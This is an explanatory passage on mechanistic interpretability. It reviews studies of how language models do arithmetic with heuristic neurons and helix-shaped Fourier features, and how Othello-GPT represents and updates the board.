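Nikankin and colleagues asked whether the rules had replaced some earlier mechanism, as trigonometry replaced memorized answers in the modular-addition network. They analyzed published copies of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout its training, from step 23,000, when the model first did reasonably well on arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000.

There was no sign that the model relied on a separate mechanism earlier in training. The final set of rule neurons formed gradually. At each earlier stage, neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution. The rest came from neurons that later lost their role, so individual rules changed while the general method stayed the same. At every stage, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a question's rules reduced accuracy to almost zero. If a separate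 mechanism had also been answering these questions, some answers should have stayed correct.

This evidence comes from Pythia-6.9B, which is bad at arithmetic. After training, it answered 30% of additions, 4% of subtractions and 75% of divisions correctly, but half of those divisions had the answer 0. The removal tests used only questions that the model got right, so they show how it reached its correct answers but not why it got so few. They also don't rule out a different mechanism before step 23,000.

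Language models replace one method with another on some tasks. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. At first the models chose the country that had appeared more often in their training text. Next they favoured whichever country came first or last in the question, and finally they chose by actual size. They reached the last phase only when the training data included enough examples of the task. When examples made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never moved beyond choosing by position, while at 1% they skipped the position phase. The phases appeared in the same order in larger models trained on ordinary text, with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared in every case.

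Chan and colleagues inferred these phases from the models' answers, so their results do not show which neurons changed. The two tasks also differ in how much their rules conflict. A preference for famous countries gives the wrong answer whenever the smaller country is more famous, so a model has to suppress it to improve. But a rule that narrows the answer to a subtraction to between 150 and 180 is still useful after the model has learned a more precise rule.

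### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

The format of a calculation affects how well a model does it. Llama-3-8B got 75% of a set of multiplications right when they were written as symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) investigated whether each format has its own neurons. For Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, they ranked neurons by importance in each format and looked for ones near the top of all three lists.

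The lists overlapped most when they contained 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists had proportionally less in common, so the most important neurons were also the most widely shared. When the researchers kept only shared neurons active in the later MLP layers, addition and subtraction still worked almost normally, but this required longer lists of 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons did far more damage than removing the same number of random ones.

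They then tried to correct the model's mistakes. They chose calculations that the model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of neurons that the two formats shared among their top 50 or so in each layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activity came from word problems, but results with code were less consistent. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

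The researchers conclude that a model fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. The repairs fit this conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than one might think from the 97% figure. The activity was copied from a successful run on the same two numbers, and some of it came from layers where a probe can already read the right answer, so the copy may have supplied that answer directly. In that case, the repairs would show that the same neurons express the answer in every format, but not that they compute it in the same way.

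Naganna and colleagues also classified the rules that each shared neuron follows in all three formats, using the types from the earlier study. Between any two formats, the overlap in a neuron's types averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 31% of neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats. For addition the figure was 54%, about ten times what random assignment would give. Most neurons therefore follow similar rules in each format, but often not identical ones.

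*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared how three models that accept images handle five tasks, including arithmetic, in text and in pictures. On average, the circuits for the text and picture versions of a task shared only 18% of their parts. The parts that produce the answer could still be swapped between the two circuits, and most of the difference was in how the models processed the picture.

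### How organized the rules are

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models, including Llama 3 8B, have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. This is more order than the term "bag of heuristics" suggests. For 347 + 231, the model normally answers 578. When the researchers replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773, only the last digit changed, and the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

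The rule neurons seem to fit into these groups. In a small sample, the researchers found a parity neuron in the units group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They suggest that many of the rules are fragments of digit-by-digit circuits. The rules might also all come from periodic representations of numbers. Either way, describing each neuron on its own would miss part of how the rules are organized.

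Nobody has found how the groups handle carrying, so they do not amount to schoolbook addition. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced the units-digit activity for 347 + 231 with that from 347 + 415, the units digit of the answer became 2, from 7 + 5 = 12. Carrying the 1 would have made the answer 582, but the model mostly shifted towards 572. Dalton (2026) notes in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that no study has found a mechanism in a language model that both changes a digit and correctly updates the carry. In tests on Olmo-3-7B, Dalton could read the carry from the model's activity with probes, but none of 64 attempts to patch that activity produced the answer that a changed carry should give.

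A bag of rules may not need a separate step for carrying or borrowing. Done digit by digit, 226 − 68 requires borrowing, since 6 is less than 8. But if one rule puts the result between 150 and 160, that range already accounts for the borrow, and a second rule that gives the last digit as 8 is enough to determine the answer, 158.

### Between a table and an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with many memorized rules, which is something between using a robust algorithm and memorizing answers. The four marks of a table-like mechanism help describe this more precisely.

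A table of sums for every ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 300 would need 90,601 entries, while the circuit for addition has 3,200 important neurons in its middle and late layers. The researchers did not measure how the number of neurons grows with the range of numbers. If range rules keep the same width, doubling the range would require about twice as many of them, while a table would need about four times as many entries. The number of rules for last digits and remainders would not have to grow. By this reasoning, the bag of heuristics grows more slowly than a table but faster than the schoolbook procedure.

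For whole numbers from 0 to 300, 45,451 subtractions have a result of zero or more, and 4,216 of those have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron that responds to results in that range therefore applies to about 9% of cases. That makes it more general than a table entry, which applies to one case, but less general than a step in an algorithm that applies to all of them.

Language models reuse intermediate properties, such as "the result ends in 8", across thousands of questions, and the neurons that represent these properties work whether a question is written in symbols, words or code. This reuse is the clearest difference from a table of memorized answers. However, no single property is enough to determine the answer, unlike the total in schoolbook modular addition.

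The experiments provide little evidence about how models handle calculations they have not seen, because the researchers did not hold any out of training. Sums of small numbers are common in text, so a model may have seen many of the test questions before. A range or remainder rule would apply just as well to a new pair of numbers, but high accuracy on familiar pairs does not prove that the model's rules work on new ones.

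The conclusion may also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Schoolbook methods work on separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with one token per digit might work differently. Baeumel and colleagues found such a difference in Gemma 2 9B, which produces its answers one digit at a time. Just before it produced the hundreds digit, most neurons in its later layers responded to the hundreds. A smaller group responded briefly to the tens, perhaps to check for a carry, and none responded to the units.

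Longer numbers also require several steps, even in models that read three digits at once. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. In most mistakes, the model either shifted one number a few places relative to the other or got a carry wrong where a column added up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They look more like slips in a column-by-column procedure than missing entries in a table, although answers alone cannot show which mechanism produced them.

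## How language models reuse one addition mechanism across tasks

A neuron that responds to even results has a pattern that repeats every two numbers, and one that responds to results ending in 5 has a pattern that repeats every ten. The networks trained on modular addition also relied on repeating patterns, so the narrow rules in language models might all use one periodic representation of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such a representation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right, respectively.

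### Numbers on a helix

When the researchers gave GPT-J single numbers, the residual stream after the first layer had strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers up to 99, it also moved steadily in one direction as the numbers increased. A point that circles while it moves forward traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore described the vector for a number *a* as a combination of nine quantities:

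$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

The first quantity is the straight part of the helix. For each period *T*, the numbers go around a circle once every *T* steps. Researchers call these positions on the circles Fourier features.

On the period-10 circle, 36 is 6/10 of a turn from the start and 59 is 9/10. Together they make one full turn and 5/10 of another, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the period-100 circle, the sum is at 95/100 of a turn, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away, so the shorter periods help separate 95 from its neighbours. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, and only the straight part can distinguish them.

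Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence that a model uses numbers in this way. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. If writers use multiples of ten more than other numbers, the count has a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, but you can't tell from how often 37 occurs that it ends in 7. The researchers also trained several kinds of network on the same text. A simple probe could read a number's last digit fairly well from a transformer's embeddings, but it did no better than chance on those of an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, even though the LSTM's period-10 peak was larger. Fu and colleagues proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work, because differences among numbers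 with the same last digit can obscure the differences between digits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark went further by intervening on the activity. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activity at that number with the helix for the original one, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. They compared the helix with several other replacements, each at the layer where it worked best:

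| Replacement | Rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's actual activity for the number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight part | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activity varies most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activity. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no relevant effect, so nine quantities are not enough to fit an arbitrary pattern. Removing the helix from the activity at a number did roughly as much damage as removing all the activity there.

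The helix was almost as good for subtracting 23. It did worse than the nine main directions for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, so the vectors for numbers probably contain other structure that those tasks use.

### How GPT-J combines two helices

GPT-J has 28 layers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark divide its addition into three stages after the model has represented the two numbers:

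1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18, with some help from attention heads, produce a helix for *a* + *b*.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

To test this, the researchers replaced activity at the last position with a fitted helix for the sum. At some layers, the helix's nine quantities preserved the answer better than the 27 directions in which that activity varied most. The most important 1% of neurons were enough for GPT-J to complete 80% of the prompts when every other neuron was held at its average. The researchers described the input to each of these neurons as a sum of straight-line terms and waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Replacing the real values with these descriptions preserved about 75% of the performance. Up to layer 18, the neurons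 varied mainly with *a* and *b* separately, while later ones varied mainly with the sum.

The second stage of this account is unconfirmed. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole procedure the Clock and suspect that the MLP layers multiply sines and cosines, as in the trigonometric method for modular addition, but they could not isolate this multiplication. The layers produce a helix for the sum, which the Pizza method or a set of narrow rules might also produce. This helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be one of several methods that a model uses together.

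The roles of attention and MLP layers in addition may also vary between models. In 2024, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reported that MLP layers mainly estimated the size of the answer from long-period waves, while attention layers used short-period waves to determine properties such as parity. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly move the numbers, and the MLP layers do most of the combining.

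### Two paths to 36 + 59

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model, adds 36 and 59. They re-expressed the activity of the model's MLP layers as features, then mapped which features activated which others.

Two main paths led to the answer. One combined "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get a sum that ends in 5. Only 95 fits both. The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the right answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include just one that ends in 5. The model therefore needs no separate step for carrying the 1.

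The last-digit path contains a small stored table of digit sums. One of its features responds to 6 + 9 and activates another feature for sums that end in 5. The model recognizes pairs of digits first and then groups them by the last digit of their sum. A single step would not be enough, because of the same limit that applied to athletes' names. A neuron that only adds up a separate score for each digit cannot respond to 6 + 9 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 6 + 3 or 2 + 9.

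Interventions on the model mostly confirmed the map. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the features for sums ending in 5 weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. One would expect this if the 9 counted twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which matches neither path.

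The 6 + 9 feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model predicted that the observation would end at minute 45. Another text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

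The model can use the table's output as an intermediate value instead of giving it as the answer. When given (4 + 5) × 3 as a line of computer code, the model correctly produced 27. Its features for 4 + 5 pushed towards the output 9, but they also activated later features that used the 9 in the multiplication.

A complete table of answers needs 10,000 entries for numbers up to 99 and a million for numbers up to 999, while the digit table inside the procedure needs 100 in both cases. Its entry for 6 + 9 applies to every sum whose first number ends in 6 and whose second ends in 9, including pairs of numbers that never occurred together in training. The split multiplication table on a chip similarly combined small stored parts. The size path is more like a complete table, because it needs more entries to keep its estimates accurate enough as the range of numbers grows. The researchers traced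 only some of the model's activity, so other paths may contribute to the answer.

### Adding months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months, like weekdays, as points on a circle, and could in principle go halfway round the circle from August to February.

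To locate the calculation, the researchers searched for a few directions in the residual stream that carried the starting month, the number to add or the answer. They tested each set of directions by copying activity along it from one question to another. For example, copying the activity for the starting month October into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the starting month or the number to add worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while copying the answer now worked nearly every time. The same pattern appeared for weekdays and hours, and a similar one for plain sums. Probes detected no circle of months at this position until layers 22 to 25, so the model had combined the inputs before any such circle appeared there.

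Feucht and colleagues then copied activity between different tasks. When they copied activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. For months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of such transfers at the best layers gave the predicted answer, and for months the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. When they copied activity from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model answered 14. These transfers produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both correspond to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

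The transferred activity sometimes made 114 more likely than the correct sum, 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it counts months, because the sums are always small. The circles they found have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100. This means 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and a model that received only these positions could not tell them apart.

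The model was much less reliable at converting a sum to a month, weekday or hour than at adding. The table shows the model's accuracy by the number of cycles the sum spans. For months, the three columns cover sums up to 12, 24 and 36.

| Task | Within one cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% | 65.3% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% | 71.4% |
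| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% | 70.8% |

The model scored 97.2% on plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. When it got a question about months wrong, it had often done the addition correctly. For example, it failed to answer June for "twenty months after October", but copying activity from that question into a plain sum could produce 30, the correct total of 10 (for October) and 20. Across the months questions it got wrong, 63% of these transfers produced the right sum.

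Feucht and colleagues did not analyze how the conversion works. It might be a small table that links 13 to January, 14 to February and so on, with weaker links for rarer cases. The fall in accuracy would fit such a table, and the model was surprisingly poor at explicit questions about remainders after division by 7, 12 and 24. But accuracy alone cannot rule out a more general method that works badly on larger numbers.

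### Twenty-eight neurons

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Feucht and colleagues chose them because their output vectors lay largely along the directions that carried the answer to plain sums. By the same criterion, 16 of them mattered for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and switching off every other neuron in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The remaining errors occurred mostly when both numbers were large, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. The rest of the model was still running, so this result does not show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves.

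The neurons form separate groups, one for each of the six periods. One period-10 neuron responded the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seventeen hours after 16:00 and seven months after June. Each neuron contributes an arrow on the circle for its period, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points to the sum. For 8 + 6, the period-5 group points to a position that 14 shares with 4, 9 and 19. On the period-20 circle, 14 has a different position from all three.

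The neurons also provide part of the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in a Llama model multiplies two readings of the residual stream, unlike the simpler neurons in GPT-J. In one period-5 neuron, the first reading was high when the starting hour was a multiple of 5, and the second was high when the number of hours to add was one more than a multiple of 5. About 17 of the 28 neurons separated the two inputs like this on questions about months, weekdays and hours. None did so on plain sums, where both readings depended on both numbers. These neurons therefore combine the inputs somewhat differently across tasks, even though they produce the same kind of result.

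To test whether the circles affect the answer, the researchers trained probes on plain sums and used them to change positions on the circles in other tasks. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This generally worked, but they had to scale the new circle positions to ten times their usual size. They think this suggests that later layers may also use other information.

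Queloz and Beckmann describe the circuit as truly general and reliable, and as a reason to trust the model on unseen additions. The experiments support the first description better than the second, because the same neurons handle several subjects, but the model often computes the correct sum and then gives the wrong month. The study covers only one model and includes no questions that require counting backwards, such as "four months before July".

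Other experiments suggest that models share an addition step more widely than the steps that interpret a question. *All for One* (2025) isolated a part of Llama-3-8B that could handle prompts such as "A + B =". This part also handled "The sum of A and B is" as well as the full model did. On a word problem about two children's cookies, it kept only about 0.5% of the full model's performance, although the full model was right 99.8% of the time. The isolated part may have lacked what the model needs to work out which numbers to add. In the same model, Naganna and colleagues could read the answer with a probe from about the same layer onwards in symbols, code and word problems. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared 13 models on the same problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. It found that models that share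 more circuitry across formats also generalize better between them.

### When a narrow rule is also a wave

The periodic account and the bag of heuristics can describe the same neuron. Suppose that *s* is the sum and a neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10} - 0.9\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if *s* ends in 5 and 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6. The neuron therefore fires only for sums that end in 5. Researchers could correctly describe it as either a last-digit heuristic or a reading of the period-10 circle. Similarly, a rule for even results reads the period-2 circle, and a rule for results with 6 as their tens digit reads an arc of the period-100 circle. Two of the 28 neurons respond to parity. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as we would expect under either description.

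Other rules fit the circles less well. A neuron that used only the period-100 circle could not respond to results from 150 to 180 without also responding to results from 50 to 80, so it would also need information about overall size. A rule for results divisible by 8 repeats every eight numbers, which is not one of the periods that Feucht and colleagues found. The division neurons that respond to a few unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7, don't follow a simple wave. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, and these don't repeat at regular intervals either.

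Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features give only a partial view, because models use many other features and heuristics across the four arithmetic operations. Some of these heuristics may rely on Fourier features. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that a mechanistic explanation must cover both how a model represents numbers and how later parts of the model transform them. By that standard, a list of neurons and their rules leaves out what the rules have in common. Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate groups of neurons for each digit, similarly argue that models do arithmetic through structured processes, not just heuristics.

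For addition, the evidence for a shared representation is strong. The model uses the same neurons to add plain numbers and to count months, and probes trained on sums can change the month that it names. Rules catalogued only from plain sums would give no particular reason to expect either result. The ablation evidence for heuristics doesn't count against a shared representation, because both accounts identify many of the same neurons as important. But the helix explains multiplication and division less well, and there the many-rules account still covers more of what researchers have observed. Queloz and Beckmann describe addition in a way that fits both accounts, as several parallel calculations that are each ambiguous on their own but jointly determine the answer.

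A more decisive experiment would change the representation while leaving the original numbers in place. GPT-J is a good candidate because both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied it. While the model works on 36 + 59, researchers could move the sum on the shorter circles after layer 18 so that it ends in 8 instead of 5. If the later neurons use a shared sum, those labelled "ends in 5" should stop firing, those labelled "ends in 8" should start, and the answer should become 98. If each neuron instead applies its own rule to the two original numbers, the same neurons should keep firing and the answer should stay 95. Feucht and colleagues came close to this test when they changed the circles, but they measured the model's answers and did not check whether neurons with known rules switched as predicted. The large changes they needed suggest the result could be mixed, with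 some neurons using the shared sum and others the original numbers.

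## How a network trained on Othello moves tracks the board

A network trained on the moves of a board game may need to track the current position of the pieces, which appears in neither its input nor its output. Othello is a convenient test of whether a network does this, because a single move can change many squares and researchers can always calculate the correct board.

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A letter gives a square's row and a number gives its column, so C5 is directly above D5. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (across, down or diagonally) between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot do this must pass.

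The game starts with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. If black opens with C5, the black discs on C5 and E5 trap the white disc on D5, which turns black. If white replies with C6, the white discs on C6 and E4 trap the same disc diagonally, and it turns white again. D5 has changed colour twice, but it doesn't appear in the list of moves, which contains only C5 and C6.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights, to continue lists of Othello moves. The training data came from 20 million games of random legal moves. It represented each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary symbol and did not indicate that the squares form a grid, that discs have colours or that they flip. Because the moves were random, the best possible prediction was to give every legal move the same probability,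 so the network learned which moves are legal, not which are good.

On games outside the training data, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the network had just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained a second network on data with no games that open with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. On the missing games, the second network's top move was illegal 0.02% of the time. A memorized table of move lists would have contained none of these games. Some of their positions may still have occurred in training, because different move lists can lead to the same board, but to benefit from that, the network would first have to work out the board from the moves.

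### Reading and editing the board

A world model is an internal record of the situation behind the data. To look for one, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. The error rate of probes with a hidden layer of their own fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

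In the experiment mentioned earlier, where a disc changed from black to white, the researchers edited the network's record of the board. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's reading of one square changed. They had to do this at several layers because later layers could undo a single edit. To test the effect, they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine highest-ranked moves and counted every wrong or missing move. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

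The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Such boards never occur in training, so the network can't have stored a list of legal moves for each of them.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board. Their probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move. With this coding, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

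The coding matters because "mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's turns. Suppose the network has one direction for "mine" or "yours" and another for whose turn it is. A probe for black discs must respond only to "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's turns. No weighted sum can do this, because of the same limit that applied to athletes' names.

Editing became simpler too, since adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" at every layer was enough to change a disc's colour, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that linear probes also work on much smaller networks, including one with a single layer.

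### How much of the board is predictable without flips

A probe can score well even if the network computes no flips, because the list of moves already reveals much of the board. A square stays empty until someone plays on it, and many discs have the colour of the player who placed them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far this goes. Garg trained ordinary statistical models to predict the state of each square from simple summaries of the moves, without simulating any flips, and compared them with probes of Othello-GPT:

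| Method | Squares classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Prediction from the move number and the square's location | 62% |
| The same, plus information about the most recent moves | 66% |
| The same, plus who played on the square and when | 80% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 89.2% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 98.6% |

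The linear probe for black and white does worse than the best prediction that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. But the probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of the gap between that prediction and a perfect score.

Garg's nonlinear probe closes only 45% of the gap, but it had fewer training examples than the original probes. The 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would close roughly 90% of it. The claim that the network tracks the board therefore still holds, mainly because of the "mine" and "yours" coding. Garg adds that a prediction based on rough guesses about flips would be harder to beat. This matters because the network itself may partly rely on such guesses.

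### Two sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same design on mixtures of Othello and a variant. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip, so it differs from Othello only when a move traps three or more discs in a line. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player can play on any empty square next to one of their own discs.

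The networks represented the board in much the same way for both games. Vectors from probes trained on one game could edit that representation in the other almost as well as vectors from probes trained on that game.

In a third mixture, the second game was ordinary Othello with the symbols for the squares scrambled. The board vectors for the two versions seemed unrelated at first, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After a suitable rotation in each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled vectors. The network had therefore learned two copies of the same board structure, one rotated relative to the other.

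Othello and NoMidFlip can produce different boards from the same list of moves. The network handled this by adding a small circuit to the shared board. The MLP in the fourth layer wrote a signal about the squares where the two games' boards differed, and one attention head in the fifth layer passed it on. Chawla and colleagues looked at moves that were legal in only one of the two games. Before any intervention, 48% of the probability on these moves was on those legal in Othello. Pushing the circuit towards Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%.

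With DelFlank, the network mostly tracked a single board. For lists of moves legal in both games, probes read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Random DelFlank games almost never stay legal in Othello beyond about 12 moves, so tracking both boards would rarely help.

### One neuron's rule

These experiments show what the networks represent, but not how they compute it. Othello-GPT has to compute the state of the board from the moves, then use it to determine which moves are legal.

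Empty squares are easy to track, because a square is empty until it appears in the list of moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes how attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares players have used. Immediately after these heads, Nanda and colleagues could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

Colours are harder to track because each flip depends on the results of earlier flips. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces how neuron 421 in the second layer helps track them. The finding comes from a project by Lin and colleagues, which Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) later extended in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*.

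The neuron deals with the column below A4, a square on the top edge. If a player's move to A4 traps discs in this column, they take that player's colour. The other player moves next, so the network should now classify them as "yours". It does so in four steps:

1. A neuron in the first layer fires when the latest move is A4. Its output pushes neuron 421 to fire.
2. Another neuron in the first layer can block neuron 421. It fires if someone plays A4 while B4 is still empty.
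3. If B4 is already in the list of moves, three attention heads carry this information to the current position and keep the blocking neuron silent.
4. Neuron 421 then fires and adds a vector that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The neuron is also inactive when C4 is empty, probably through a similar mechanism. Its complete rule is that if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who just moved.

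This is a good guess, but it is not a rule of Othello. The neuron's output doesn't depend on whether the player has another disc further down the column to trap the discs against. A move to A4 may instead trap discs only along the top row or a diagonal. In 13 of 50 games, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "yours" after a player took A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron correctly did not fire. In the other seven, the neuron fired and shifted the network's representation of the board in the wrong direction. The network still reached the right answer in all seven, but in six of them not until the fourth or fifth layer.

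In the position the note examines most closely, this rule explains only 20% to 25% of the change in how the network classified C4 between the first and second layers. Two other neurons that affect the same column also made large contributions. The note conjectures that the network works out the whole board by combining very many such rules, but leaves this broader claim for future work. The detailed evidence for one rule makes the conjecture plausible but does not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside the rules.

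### From the board to the legal moves

Once the board is known, finding the legal moves takes only local checks. A move to an empty square is legal if, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of opposing discs starts at the next square and ends at one of the player's own discs. The 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns, counting each direction and length separately.

Singh and colleagues looked for neurons with short rules of this kind. They fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict how strongly each neuron fired from the state of each square, the latest move and the discs that had just flipped. Trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, which the researchers call layer 5 because they count from 0.

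The limit of four questions may cause the trees to miss some rules. To recognize a move that traps three discs in a line, a neuron would have to respond to five conditions: an empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's own. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees can miss both such rules and neurons that respond to continuous quantities.

The trees captured much of what the neurons do. When the researchers replaced the outputs of well-described neurons with their trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons or held them at their average activity, performance dropped sharply, especially for neurons in the sixth and seventh layers.

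A more specific test used two patterns for each of the 60 squares, such as a diagonal and a row that both make a move there legal. The researchers switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. In positions where only that pattern made the move legal, its probability fell by an average of 0.057. Where only the second pattern did, it fell by 0.031. The contrast was clearer for large drops and for squares outside the middle 16:

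| Drop in the move's probability | Pattern whose neurons were off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| To below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| To below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| To below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons evidently help the network recognize the patterns that their trees describe. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also has other mechanisms.

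One of these may be a shortcut for the late game. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, the remaining empty squares are more likely to be legal moves, so the network may be able to use cruder cues, such as whether a square is surrounded by discs. Even in late positions, though, editing the internal board changed the predicted moves.

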